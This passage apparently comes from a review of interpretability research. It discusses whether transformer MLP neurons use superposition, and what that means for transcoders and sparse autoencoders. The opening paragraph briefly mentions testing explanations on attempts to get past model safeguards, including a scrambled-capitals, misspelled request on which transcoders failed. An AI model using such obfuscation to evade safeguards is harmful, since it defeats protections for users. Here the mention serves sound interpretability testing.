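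Success on familiar text may not carry over to the inputs that worry safety researchers most. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make models behave strangely. Transcoders have already failed on a request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Using neurons directly avoids reconstruction error, but the neurons' descriptions could still be wrong on such text. testingthewaters also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

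### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that a typical well-trained model with no spare capacity stores extra features in overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. Her view is an intermediate one in a dispute where people often treat a model as having superposition either everywhere or nowhere.

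One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more than a layer's neurons do. Neurons in many layers write to the stream, and it has too few dimensions to keep their output directions from overlapping, whereas each neuron in a layer has its own axis.

She also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth the effort. Suppose a neuron reads a feature of strength 1 from the stream while 25 other features are active, each overlapping with that feature by 0.04 or −0.04 at random. The interference is typically about 0.2. A neuron that represents only this feature can block nearly all of the interference with a threshold of 0.5. If the neuron also represented several unrelated features, its output would be ambiguous, and later layers would have to handle that ambiguity as well as the interference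 in the stream.

Her other evidence is that adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) produced fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. If the neurons stored many more features than there are neurons, one might expect more subcomponents. But the result comes from one small model, and some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated functions, so the count may be too low.

Some Anthropic researchers still hold the older view that neurons are polysemantic. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* described each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on the context. Even if each neuron represented a single feature, interference weights would remain a problem, because neurons would still pass information through the crowded residual stream.

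If Linsefors is right, SAEs on the hidden neurons of MLP layers, such as the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, are mostly unnecessary. Transcoders would also be harder to justify, since they replace neurons that researchers could study directly. SAEs on the residual stream would still be useful, because the stream has no meaningful coordinates and its features would overlap.

Even there, neurons provide part of a dictionary without any further training. Each neuron has a fixed output direction, and its activation is exactly how strongly it writes in that direction. But attention layers also write to the stream, and thousands of neurons may contribute to a single token. An SAE could summarise their combined output in far fewer terms, if its latents were more stable and complete than those researchers have trained so far.
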